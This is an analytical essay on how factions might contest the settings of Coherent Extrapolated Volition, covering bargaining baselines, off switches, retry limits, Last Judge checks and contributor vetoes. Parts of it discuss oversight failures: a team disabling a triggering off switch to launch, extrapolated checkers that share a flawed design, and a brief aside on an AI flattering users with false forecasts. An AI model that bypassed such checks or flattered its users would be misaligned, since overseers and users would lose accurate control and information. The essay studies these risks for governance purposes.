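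Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend a similar procedure. They distinguish it from "random dictator", in which a lottery picks one voter to decide everything, because their delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. If the delegates find no compromise, they expect roughly what such a lottery would give them, and this expectation is the negotiation baseline.

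Newberry and Ord also point out a problem with holding separate votes. Suppose three equal groups rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Different two-thirds majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whoever decides which pair comes up last can choose the winner. In CEV, that person could be a programmer. The problem disappears if the parliament takes one vote on everything, such as which AI should replace the first program, but then a single bad bargain could settle the entire future.

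### Why bargaining needs a baseline

The parliamentary model doesn't specify how delegates bargain. The discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* was an attempt to fill in the details, and covered questions such as whether delegates could blackmail one another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, instead apply a precise rule that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people.

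Under Nash's rule, a party's gain from a deal is what it would get under that deal minus what it would get without one. The rule chooses the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten doesn't change which deal wins, so the parties' utilities don't have to be on a common scale.

The split under Nash's rule depends heavily on what each party would get without a deal. Suppose a strong party and a weak one are dividing a future worth 1. If each would get nothing without a deal, the rule gives them 0.50 each. If the strong party would get 0.40 and the weak one 0.10, the rule gives them 0.65 and 0.35. Their wishes and weights are the same in both cases. A faction that cannot change the weights may therefore try to change what happens if talks fail.

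### The spiteful 1%

In 2023 Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, pointed out that the parliament's baseline gives great power to people who want to hurt others.

Suppose 1% of people are spiteful. If they ruled, the result would be worth −100 to everyone else, whereas ordinary rule would be worth 1. An empty future would be worth 0. If a random draw decides who rules, the others expect

(0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01.

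They would rather give the spiteful people the entire future in return for a promise to do no harm, because they value that outcome at 0.

Let q be the share of spiteful people and h the harm their rule would do to everyone else, with the value of ordinary rule set at 1. The others' expected value is (1 − q) − qh, which is negative once h exceeds (1 − q)/q. That threshold is 9 times the value of ordinary rule if 10% of people are spiteful, 99 times if 1% are, and almost a million times if one in a million is. Smaller groups must therefore threaten greater harm, but a superintelligence might be able to inflict it.

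*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes Cederborg's original, harsher case, in which a few fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and want all heretics to suffer as much as possible.

1. The fanatics' delegates intend to vote for the maximum punishment. They believe that even a few votes give it some chance of winning.
2. The heretics' delegates believe this too. They can remove the danger only by offering the fanatics something they would prefer to a small chance of the maximum punishment.
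3. The fanatics are willing to trade that small chance for a near-certain lesser punishment. The two sides agree, and the parliament votes for the lesser punishment.

The "lesser" punishment can still be appalling, provided the AI can think of something far worse. Cederborg imagines the AI creating 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tormenting them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. A reviewer of his post noted that the same thing can happen on a small scale, in an example with five people, one sadist, cake and spanking.

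The fanatics have too few votes to win, but the heretics give in because the parliament requires their delegates to believe in the lottery, which will never take place. Cederborg considers dropping this pretence, but then any united majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Ignoring empty threats wouldn't solve the problem either, because the fanatics are sincere. Extrapolation might cure many of them, especially those whose hatred is based on false beliefs. But if the harm they could do were large enough, extrapolation would have to cure nearly all of them.

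### How much the spiteful could really get

People who would give up everything to avoid the baseline may not have to. A spiteful person who accepts half the future in exchange for peace may also be better off than he would be without a deal.

Under Nash's rule, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the threat. Suppose there are 100 people, one of them spiteful, and a random draw decides who takes control if talks fail. The spiteful person values doing the greatest harm he can at 1, owning the whole future peacefully at 0.5, and having anyone else in charge at 0. The others lose value in proportion to how much they give him.

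If his rule would harm each of them by 100, Nash's rule gives him about 3% of the future, which is three times his equal share. He gets the whole future only if the harm reaches about 9,800. If it reaches ten million, Nash's rule even selects a punishment that harms each of the others by 100, as long as he values that punishment at 0.75.

A bargain also requires both sides to gain. If the fanatics wanted only the exact opposite of what everyone else wanted, no deal could benefit both. In the parliament, each side would then vote for its own plan and the 99% would win. Cederborg's argument therefore works only if the fanatics will settle for less than the maximum punishment. That seems realistic, since many people who want their enemies to suffer would choose a guaranteed revenge over a tiny chance of a harsher one.

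The 2004 coherence rule guards against the fanatics better than the parliament does, because the fanatics are few, their victims would object intensely, and the AI needs more agreement to act than to refrain. Cederborg's example shows how much protection both minorities and majorities could lose when the builders replace a simple power to block with a right to bargain.

In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV. He did not propose another baseline.

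### Whom other baselines favor

| What happens if talks fail | Who bargains from strength | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person rules | Large groups, and anyone who would do terrible harm | The spiteful demand payment for holding back |
| The AI does nothing | People who would do well without it | The old, sick and poor must make the largest concessions |
| The AI follows the present distribution of power | Rich people and armed states | The weak get little, and factions arm before the talks |
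| The AI acts only on plans that nobody vetoes | People who do not mind waiting | One person can stop everything |

If the AI does nothing when negotiation fails, the worst threats disappear, because spiteful people could do only as much harm as they already can. But this default favors those who have less to lose from a failed negotiation. An 80-year-old who hopes the AI will cure aging has much more to lose than a healthy 20-year-old, so she may have to accept a smaller share of whatever else she wants. A rival team that expects to finish its own AI next year would be in an even better position than the 20-year-old, because it would probably win if this AI did nothing.

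Using the present distribution of power as the baseline comes closest to removing the strong factions' motive to seize the project. If the baseline gives each of them what it could expect from a fight, any deal they all accept must be at least as good for them as fighting. The weak would still gain something, as in the example where the weaker party's share rose from 0.10 to 0.35. But governments would have a reason to build up their armies before the talks, and a cruel government could demand extra for not using its army.

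Giving each person a veto seems safest for minorities. It also gives spiteful people less power than a random draw would, because they could block a good future but not impose a terrible one. But with eight billion vetoes, at least one person would probably refuse almost any plan. Some would refuse out of conviction and others to get a better offer, and a person who wanted everyone else to have nothing could bring that about with a veto.

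### A veto over wishes about oneself

Cederborg suggests a narrower protection, in which the AI would ignore a wish about a particular person, Steve, unless it reflected concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approved of counting it. The same rule would apply to everyone. The fanatics could still ask for temples and land, but their wish to see Steve suffer would not count, so his delegate would not have to make concessions to get them to drop it.

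This rule would remove the threat in the thought experiment without giving anyone a veto over the whole future. But builders would have to decide which wishes are about Steve and which show concern for him. For example, an inquisitor might sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. If Steve wanted to torture artificial minds, other people's wish to stop him would be partly about him, and he would not approve of it, so a literal version of the rule might protect torturers as well as victims. Cederborg considers this kind of personal influence necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

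The rule would also take power from movements that want to control how others live, and persecuted minorities would gain the most. The al-Qaeda programmers in the 2004 essay want to subordinate women to men, but most of that wish would count only if the women agreed. The programmers would have reason to object to the rule, as they would to a bill of rights.

Cederborg goes further and argues against any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV. He thinks such an AI would be extremely dangerous to each person simply because she would have almost no influence over which wishes about her it adopted. That seems too strong, because a collective program that made harmful plans very easy to block could protect people well without giving each of them special control over wishes about herself. But he is right that something has to provide that protection, and the initial dynamic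 no longer guaranteed it after Yudkowsky withdrew the coherence rule.

One defender of CEV replied that every written version is only a rough sketch of the real goal, so a flaw in a sketch does not discredit the goal, and that a sensible project would keep improving its description. The same defender suggested that extrapolated humanity might give individuals and small groups more say within their own boundaries, much as property and national borders do now. Cederborg answered that a designer could use the rough-sketch argument to excuse any flawed plan, by saying that whatever went wrong was not what he had meant.

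The defender's approach may be good engineering, but it makes the settings harder for rivals to accept. A faction deciding whether to fight needs to know what will happen if it ends up in the minority. A project that expects to keep rewriting its rule for combining wishes cannot yet answer that.

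## What the programmers may keep for themselves

The programmers would do that rewriting. A faction that cannot change who counts, or how much each person counts, may try to control the programmers instead, and what it would gain depends on which powers they keep.

Yudkowsky gives programmers no larger vote than anyone else. But he admits that their technical choices will make a huge difference whether they like it or not, and that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. He therefore tries to limit the influence they exert on purpose. His rule is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", and it leaves them four powers:

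- They may refuse to take part, or stop work they have already begun.
- They may dissolve the AI at any time before the final start, if necessary by a vote of the team.
- They may hand that decision to a Last Judge.
- If a design fails, they may try another, up to about three in all.

The programmers may not adjust CEV while it is running, and Yudkowsky would count doing so as taking over the world. Once they irrevocably start the AI, they have no special role.

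### What an off switch is worth

A faction that seized the power to steer the AI could choose the future, whereas an off switch would only let it stop this project. Most factions would lose by stopping it because they would give up their own share. The exception is a rival team that expects to finish next. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreed settings are worth 0.10 to that team, full control is worth 1, and the team would have an even chance of winning control if this project stopped. Stopping it is then worth 0.50 to the team, five times as much as letting it run. The off switch is therefore most valuable to the team in second place, which has a reason to bribe or threaten the person who holds it.

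Whoever holds the off switch can also steer the project just by threatening to use it. A founder who wants extra weight could threaten to dissolve the AI unless his colleagues change the settings, and people who badly need the AI might give way.

Yudkowsky claims that as long as the programmers can still say no, humanity will be no worse off than before. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that refusing achieves much. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he asked how a project that finds no answer and shuts down would prevent other people from building a superintelligence by other methods. He did not expect politics to stop them either, because voters would be getting enormous benefits from smarter machines. If he is right, a team that refuses to launch leaves the decision to the next team. When that team is reckless, refusing is dangerous,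 and the programmers will feel pressure to launch.

Hibbard also predicted that the US government would take over any small team that got close to building a superintelligence. He cited the case of George Davida, a computer science professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government threatened him with prison if he continued or published the work. It withdrew the order within months, but it might keep control of a superintelligence for longer.

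A government that seized the laboratory would not have to keep the programmers' promises. It could do whatever they were physically able to do, including what they had sworn not to do. Forbidding the programmers to steer the AI therefore makes their position less attractive to seize only if the builders make steering technically impossible and outsiders know it.

Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* gives the temptations of power as one reason to aim eventually for an AI that no human commands, so that programmers face those temptations for only a limited time. It also warns that overseers face the same temptations. For a first, limited AI, it suggests that programmers and overseers must both agree to a task before the AI carries it out. The programmers' consent would mean little in practice if the overseers could rebuild the technology within a month in a form that obeyed only them.

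The same arrangement could govern the launch of CEV. A faction would have to control both groups to force a launch, which is harder than controlling one. But a rival could prevent the launch by controlling either group, so adding a second group gives the rival another target.

### How far repeated refusal can steer

Yudkowsky allows retries because the first design might go badly, for example if most people turn out to be selfish at heart. The programmers could then extrapolate an idealized generic human, or one with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. None of these designs gives real people the equal votes they agreed to, so outsiders could lose much more from a retry than the term implies.

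Yudkowsky would call it gerrymandering if the programmers searched acceptable designs for one that suited them especially well. He proposes limiting them to three tries, "three being the traditional number", which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each extra bit doubles the number of options, so a choice among N options contains log₂ N bits. Three designs give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and sixteen, a number Yudkowsky considers far too many, give log₂ 16 = 4. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits. A team with three designs, whose results it cannot foresee, therefore has almost no chance of using retries to make one particular member dictator. (Strictly speaking, the team could also abandon all three designs, which makes four options and 2 bits.)

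But bits measure how finely the programmers can choose, and a great deal may depend on a coarse choice. One bit is enough to decide between a religious future and a secular one. Suppose a team wants the future to have a certain feature. It sees the result of each design in turn and rejects any result without the feature. If every design has the same independent chance of producing it, the team's chances of success are:

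| Chance per design | One try | Three tries | Sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 15% |

A team can therefore steer the outcome by repeatedly refusing results. With three tries, this works well only for features that were already fairly likely, but with sixteen the team could usually get a feature that had a one-in-ten chance of appearing on any single try. Even three tries would be useful to a movement that wants only a broadly secular or broadly religious future.

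Yudkowsky has a better safeguard than a limit of three attempts. When people's wishes fail to cohere and the program tries another definition of what humanity wants, it may check only whether people agree, not what they agree on. A faction then gains little from retries, because it learns only that the last attempt produced no agreement. Similarly, Yudkowsky would sternly warn hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers not to check whether humanity had followed the way of Islam.

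Too many retries are also unsafe. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably just be the first whose flaws were hidden. For example, suppose that 99 designs in 100 have a serious flaw and that the check misses a tenth of the flawed ones. About 11 designs in 100 would pass, so the team would need about nine attempts on average. About 10 of those 11 designs would be flawed, so the team would probably end up with a bad one.

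Programmers could get around a limit on retries by running trials that nobody counts. Yudkowsky expects them to tinker with the initial dynamic for years before they use it. During that time they could run small trials, notice which versions favour people like themselves, and choose one before the official first try. He also wants a young AI to leave a problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, when humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. He doesn't say what the programmer may answer. If the answer can settle the question, the programmer can still steer the outcome.

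### Checking the result without wanting to change it

The programmers might want to look at what CEV would do before they start it. Arbital uses the ancient Greeks to explain why this is hard. If the Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they are wise enough to build CEV instead. If they look at the result, they may be so horrified by a future without glorious deaths that they override it. If they refuse on principle to look, an unforeseen fault in their program may turn the world into paperclips before anyone has a chance to notice it.

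Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be appalled by interracial marriage, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have been. Some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He is certain that something about a good future would horrify people today, because a future that improves on the present must differ from it, so horror is weak evidence of a fault. But his general rule is to trust nothing until he has seen it work better than he does, and he thinks this rule may require a check.

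The Last Judge is a compromise in which one person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, looks once at the predicted future and returns a single bit. If the answer is "stop", Arbital would let no other information reach the programmers, and it suggests putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off in that case. Otherwise, the programmers could learn what the judge disliked and remove it from the next design. Looking is also risky for the judge, because the predicted future might contain things that would take over the mind of anyone who saw them.

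The judge's usefulness depends on how often a good future looks wrong to him. Suppose 10 predicted results in 100 contain a fatal fault. The judge stops nine of these, but he also stops 27 of the 90 good ones because they seem too strange. Only one of the 64 results he approves is faulty, so his check cuts the risk from 10% to under 2%. But 27 of his 36 refusals are mistakes, so a team that knows these figures and hears "stop" should think there is a three-in-four chance that nothing is wrong.

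Thomas Cederborg, the critic who found the flaw in the parliament's baseline, thinks a sensible team might then act on that belief. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he imagines a project whose off switch keeps triggering while a rival prepares to launch something known to be terrible. The team reasonably but wrongly concludes that the switch is faulty, so it disables the switch and launches. With the figures above, the team could think forcing the launch was safer than waiting if it put the chance of disaster from the rival's AI above one in four. Cederborg adds that the switch might fail to trigger, or that reckless people who are sure of their goal might remove it. He doesn't reject the idea of a judge, but compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sane driver and endangers one who believes it makes crashes harmless.

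A faction would gain less by capturing the judge than by capturing the programmers. If it controlled the judge, it could block a launch or force a faulty one, but it could not write its creed into the AI. Choosing the judge would still be a political fight. The Greeks would have appointed a broad-minded Greek, whose idea of an unacceptable future would have been Greek. If the team also has three tries, whoever appoints the judge can steer the outcome in the way the table describes, by choosing someone whose dislikes are predictable.

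### The majority that would own slaves

A Last Judge also has to decide what to do about a terrible result that has no technical fault. Arbital calls Yudkowsky's worry about a selfish majority the "selfish bastards" problem. In its example, Evelyn, Fred and Grace sponsor a project that counts everyone equally, and discover that 90% of people, under any reasonable extrapolation, would choose to be free to hurt or enslave artificial people. The 90% would gain so much from being God-Emperors that their wishes would outweigh the minority's even in a parliament designed to protect strong objections.

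According to the article, this would undermine all the usual reasons for the sponsors to give up control. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The sponsors would not be betraying their supporters, because the majority never supported or even permitted the project. They could not defer to humanity as a wiser judge, because by their own standards it isn't one. They could not rely on a minority's strong objections to prevent the harm, because the majority's wishes would outweigh them.

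The point about betrayal is the weakest of these. People who have not supported a project can still attack it, and they are more likely to if they learn it plans to overrule them.

The sponsors could take over the world, or they could look at the result and be tempted to edit it. Arbital proposes a procedure that is meant to prevent both.

1. The program extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out what the AI would do. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming vote, the program deletes that worry.
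2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of everyone who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution. This second extrapolation votes yes or no on the first and cannot amend it.
3. If the vote is yes, the AI carries out everyone's CEV.
4. If the vote is no, the program extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any "decision processes" that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had the power to act alone.
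5. The extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on this fallback. If they approve it, the AI carries it out.
6. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely. The team then thinks again or follows some course it agreed on earlier.

Without the deletion in the first step, extrapolated people would know about the vote and might support only plans that would pass it. The contributors would then shape the result without ever having to reject a plan. But the deletion probably also rules out some good compromises. Suppose humanity slightly prefers one plan to another, but the contributors would accept only the second. Ordinary bargaining would settle on the second. Under this procedure, extrapolated humanity proposes the first, the contributors reject it, and everyone moves on to the fallback.

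The program also removes strategic thoughts from the voters. They are not allowed to reject everyone's CEV for the sake of a fallback they expect to like better, or a more favourable design they hope will follow a shutdown. The vote is meant to determine only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

The article defends the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice contributed nothing and would ignore everyone else if she had power, but still demands a share. The contributors can answer that if acting alone is acceptable, they may act alone in leaving her out. If someone says fairness requires the contributors to run the fallback even if they would hate it, they can reply that nobody may use the contributors' own power against them. They have no duty to start an AI they would regret having built.

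This is a good answer to Alice, but it doesn't apply to everyone whose wishes might horrify the contributors. A sincere believer might want religious law for the whole galaxy because he cares about other people's souls. He would never ignore their welfare as he understands it, so the fallback still counts him. If wishes like his caused the first rejection, the second vote would probably go the same way and the project would end in shutdown.

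### Voters who share the program's mistakes

Using extrapolated contributors has a clear advantage over using a Last Judge, because no living person has to look at the result and so nobody alive can covet it. The extrapolated Greeks might also have stopped caring about glorious deaths, and would then approve a future that living Greeks would have vetoed.

Cederborg's objections to extrapolated judges apply here, although he has in mind a single person with an off switch. Builders might extrapolate a man named Steve while holding a mistaken theory of what a human mind is. Their program would then produce a mind based on Steve's neurons that differs from him in an important way. This mind would understand exactly what had happened. Knowing that it did not come from a human, it would feel it had no right to interfere with a plan that humans started, and it would approve a launch that will harm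 Steve. The real Steve wouldn't object because he doesn't understand the problem, and neither would the AI, because the faulty procedure defines its goal.

The same mistake can affect both the result and the extrapolated voters who check it. Suppose each extrapolation has a one-in-ten chance of being badly wrong. Both will be wrong one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they rely on the same mistaken theory, in which case the vote adds no protection. A human judge is less likely to share the error, which is a reason to keep one even if extrapolated contributors also vote.

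Outsiders have less protection than Steve. Cederborg's example is Bill, one person among billions, with no special connection to whoever holds the switch. A check may save Bill from a malfunctioning program, but it may also help the builders keep correcting their work until they build exactly what they intended, which could be worse for Bill than a failure. Cederborg doubts that the check can benefit Bill on balance unless Bill has some control over which wishes about him the AI adopts.

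### Whether the contributors' vote rewards racing

The contributors' vote has three possible outcomes: everyone's CEV, the fallback, or shutdown. By Yudkowsky's measure that is at most 1.6 bits, the same as three tries, but the measure doesn't reflect how many people the fallback could exclude. In the case the article worries about, it could exclude as many as 90% of humanity, or more than seven billion people. They might still live well, because everyone the program kept would care about other people's welfare. But they would have lost their say, and strong factions that expected to fail the test would have a reason to fight beforehand. For example, the fallback would exclude a conqueror whom reflection did not change, and he is the sort of person most willing to seize a laboratory.

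The veto also fits badly with Yudkowsky's thought experiment about al-Qaeda. If his contributors may reject humanity's result, he has to offer al-Qaeda's contributors the same right in their own project. Their extrapolated selves might find a secular future too horrible to allow. The two projects would then produce different futures from the same code and base, depending on who built them.

A veto held only by the winning team's contributors gives each team a reason to finish first. The following estimate is inferred from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, who did not study vetoes. Suppose that two teams would run identical programs except for whose contributors vote. Each team sees a one-in-ten chance that everyone's CEV would be as bad as disaster by its own standards but acceptable to the other team. It can replace such a result with a good fallback only if it wins. Its own success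 is then worth 1 to it and its rival's success 0.9, so enmity, the difference between the two, is 0.1 instead of zero.

If capability and recklessness count equally, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 10% when both teams know everything about each other's capability. When each knows only its own, the chance rises from 33% to 39%. When neither knows either team's capability, the chance stays at zero. So the veto would remove some, but not all, of the main benefit of agreeing on a common program.

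The reward for joining early is probably small for an individual. One of a thousand equal contributors has a thousandth of the vote, and few engineers would change jobs for that. An earlier version of the idea gave the veto to donors to Yudkowsky's institute, weighted by the percentage of their income they gave. Someone pointed out that a donor could raise his percentage by earning less, for instance by taking part of his pay as perks. A government or company that can supply most of a project's money is a larger danger. It might gain most of the weight, and the article doesn't specify how much weight is needed to reject a result.

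One possible fix is to let the contributors to every project in the agreement vote on the result, whichever project finishes first. Winning the race would then give a project no extra power to reject the result. But the parties would have to choose between two bad voting rules. Suppose that five blocs each have an independent 10% chance of finding the result horrible. If any one bloc could reject it, the result would survive only 59% of the time. If all five had to reject it, the result would almost always survive, and no bloc could count on the protection that was meant to persuade it to sign.

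Pooling the votes also doesn't settle what happens if the AI shuts down after two rejections. The contributors would still have their laboratory, their staff and the knowledge of how to aim a superintelligence. The program removes strategic thoughts only from their extrapolated selves, so the living contributors could still act strategically and build whatever they like, unless an enforceable agreement committed them to something else. A faction that controlled the winning team would value that position far more than any vote. To make it less worth seizing, the parties would have to decide before the launch what happens after a shutdown, which the article does not specify.

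## Whether any setting is neutral

A faction would have less reason to seize the laboratory, before or after a shutdown, if it thought the agreed settings were neutral. But "neutral" can mean several things. Settings are neutral in procedure if they name no faction, and neutral in effect if no faction does worse under them than any other. They are neutral in acceptance if no faction expects to gain by fighting.

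A setting can have one of these properties without the others. Weighting people by wealth names nobody but favours the rich. Weighting them by power might satisfy everyone strong enough to fight but leave the weak with almost nothing. Giving each living person an equal share names nobody, but it could still provoke a government that has far more influence today.

Neutrality of effect is also hard to define. Suppose the faction that needs only 5% of the future for its homeland and the faction that wants unlimited shrines each get half of the galaxies. They have equal resources, but only the homeland faction has everything it wants. To satisfy both equally, the program would have to give the shrine-builders about 95% of the galaxies, which rewards them for wanting more. Each faction would favour the measure that suits it, and somebody would still have to choose one.

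A setting prevents a fight only if the factions accept it. Builders could try to win that acceptance by settling the method before anyone knows the result, by finding an option so obvious that everyone converges on it, or by appealing to fairness.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

In Arbital's example, two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree to let an AI work it out. Arbital adds that they will agree more easily if the AI has no answer yet or doesn't reveal it. Neither physicist can change the result by adjusting the method, as long as the method is sound. CEV, however, has settings that do change the result, so anyone who can guess the effect of a setting has a reason to argue about it.

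The depth of idealization is a good test, because religious believers and secularists can each expect to win if people know more and think longer. In the earlier example, two hostile factions each had a 0.35 chance of winning a fight and saw no value in the other's control. Suppose the program will give the whole future to whichever faction extrapolated humanity sides with. If each is 80% sure of being vindicated, both value the program at 0.80 and fighting at only 0.35, so both accept the program.

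Now suppose a forecast that both sides trust puts the chance of a secular result at 90%. Accepting is then worth 0.10 to the believers, so they fight. Once the factions share a forecast, both accept only if it gives each side at least a 35% chance. Their earlier agreement lasted because each side was sure the result would favor it, though they could not both be right. In Fearon's theory of war, two sides may fight when both are sure of winning, but here the same confidence keeps the peace, at least until one side learns otherwise.

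The depth of extrapolation affects how easily anyone can forecast the result. At short distance, opinion polls are a fair guide. About three-quarters of the world's people identify with some religion, though not the same one, so a secularist who knew this would refuse to stop the extrapolation there. At medium distance, polls are a much weaker guide and both sides can stay hopeful, which is why the al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment ask for it. They choose that depth because of a forecast, so they are not really ignorant of the result, but disagree with him about it.

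Extrapolating a long distance would keep everyone ignorant of the result, which makes the settings harder to fight over, but it also gives people less reason to want the result or support the settings. Yudkowsky can imagine handing the world to a volition that nobody today understands, but he would want an understandable reason for doing so: "Otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care."

### Why "knowing more" is not one direction

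Depth also involves more than one choice, because the phrases that define extrapolation can lead to different results. Many religious people wish they had more faith, so a program that made them "more the people they wished they were" might make them more devout, while one that only taught them facts might not. Arbital lists self-knowledge and self-control among the things extrapolation should improve, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A priest who struggles with doubt could gain self-control by mastering the doubt, or by admitting that he no longer believes.

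The program also has to simulate people growing up together, which means choosing which social influences to include. Yudkowsky would let it leave out those that are not worth extrapolating, and gives the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show as an example. A strict sect might want to leave out secular universities for the same reason.

Thinking longer also requires choosing which arguments to pursue. Every argument has counterarguments, which have counterarguments of their own. If each had three, a debate ten steps deep would contain 59,049 lines of argument, and a real one would contain far more. Philosophers who have read the same books still disagree about the conclusion and about which line deserves more attention. Some critics therefore think humanity needs to work out what good philosophical reasoning is before it relies on anyone's extrapolated reflection. They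 doubt that AI will help much by default, because it is easiest to train on problems with quick, clear feedback, and philosophy has hardly any.

Yudkowsky tells people who want their own creed built in that CEV already covers them, because if some scripture really is the source of all goodness, extrapolated humanity will discover this. He gives a similar answer to people who think a machine without a soul should not predict them. If humanity would object on reflection, the program should find that out and stop. This should reassure a believer who thinks that honest inquiry leads to his faith, but it offers nothing to one who thinks faith comes from obedience and that too much inquiry destroys it. Although CEV's design mentions neither believer, only the first can accept its method on his own terms.

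Some people would also know more than others. Programmers who spend years testing the initial dynamic will learn which outcomes it tends to favor, and outsiders will know this. Outsiders could ask their own AI systems for a forecast, but an AI that flatters its users might predict victory for every faction. That would help the factions agree, but at least one of them would be badly mistaken about the outcome.

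### What people choose behind a veil

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a much stricter kind of ignorance. He asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tried this on 2,508 people recruited online.

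Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four, with an AI assistant that could help some of the players. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies the participants thought they were human. Each player had a field, and the fields ranged from very poor to very rich. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant: help the players in the worst fields, or harvest as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose after.

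| Study | People recruited | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Players knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No clear effect |

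An effect of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72% in favour of helping the worst-off. The small first study's figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 37.6.

People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in what they chose, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk and 1% for their left-right political orientation. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants political opponents to agree on a rule for an AI.

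Weidinger and colleagues then told everyone which new field they had been randomly assigned and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck to their choice when it now put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30% of those who had known their field all along. Choosing in ignorance made people more loyal to the principle, but a third of them still dropped it. The new round was imaginary, and the real harvest had paid at most £1.50, so the temptation to drop the principle would be far greater with the future at stake.

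The experiments are an easy test in other ways. The participants lived in Britain and chose between only two principles. In the fifth study, the veil no longer had a clear effect when the principles appeared only as charts with neutral labels, so the wording of the options may matter a great deal. Whoever writes the public description of CEV's settings could influence which ones people find fair.

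The veil also hid more than any faction could forget. Rawls's choosers do not know who they are, but an al-Qaeda programmer knows his religion, and a president knows how many warheads she has. Even choosers behind a perfect veil might not agree on one rule. Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off, but the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximize total welfare. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people preferred a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and as much as possible beyond that.

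### When being right is a matter of rank

A more recent objection is that people profess moral views largely to gain status, and rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. If so, a faction cares about whose values win as well as what the AI does. A church might get every shrine it wanted and still feel humiliated if the AI announced that humanity had outgrown its doctrine. No settings can be neutral in effect between factions that each want to rank above the others, because only one can come first.

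The objection rests more on everyday observation than on measurement, and it probably goes too far. Participants in the harvesting game believed no other player would learn who had chosen the principle, yet many still gave up money to help the worst-off. To the extent that the objection is right, it favours an AI that acts quietly and never declares a winner, because preventing disasters and leaving temples alone threatens people's pride less than publishing humanity's final verdict on God.

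### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a Schelling point, or focal point, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He thought that even people who could not communicate and preferred different options would settle on whichever one stood out, if reaching agreement mattered much more to them than which option they agreed on. Arbital treats extrapolating everybody as such a point, but the commenter who listed five rival weightings replied that none was a strong focal point, and certainly none was so strong that nobody could argue for another.

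Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how well people coordinate on an obvious choice when their interests conflict. They asked people to imagine playing a game with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student (instructions in their *Web Appendix*). Each player would pick either the famous Sears Tower or a less famous skyscraper, and both would win money if they picked the same building.

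When two players who chose the same building each got $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two of them paired at random would match 82% of the time. When a match instead paid one player $100 and the other $101, with the building determining who got the extra dollar, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two players would match about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in the most extreme cases, payoff differences of only 2% made people coordinate less often than they would have by choosing at random.

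The factions in a fight over CEV have far more than one dollar in a hundred at stake, since some of them would lose most of their influence under equal weights. Defenders of equal weights might answer that people will try harder to agree when the world is at stake. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that larger prizes made no difference to coordination when a match paid the players unequally, though they helped when it paid both equally. This gives the defenders' argument little support.

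Isoni and colleagues tested whether people coordinate better when they do not know what an option will bring others, and so have less reason to quarrel over it. In their game, two players each claimed discs on a table without talking, and got nothing if they both claimed the same one. One disc lay nearer to each player, which gave them an obvious way to divide the discs. When players knew only what the discs were worth to themselves, they could not ignore that knowledge, and they coordinated no better than when both knew there was a conflict. When nobody knew any exact values, the obvious division helped more, though still less than when there was no conflict.

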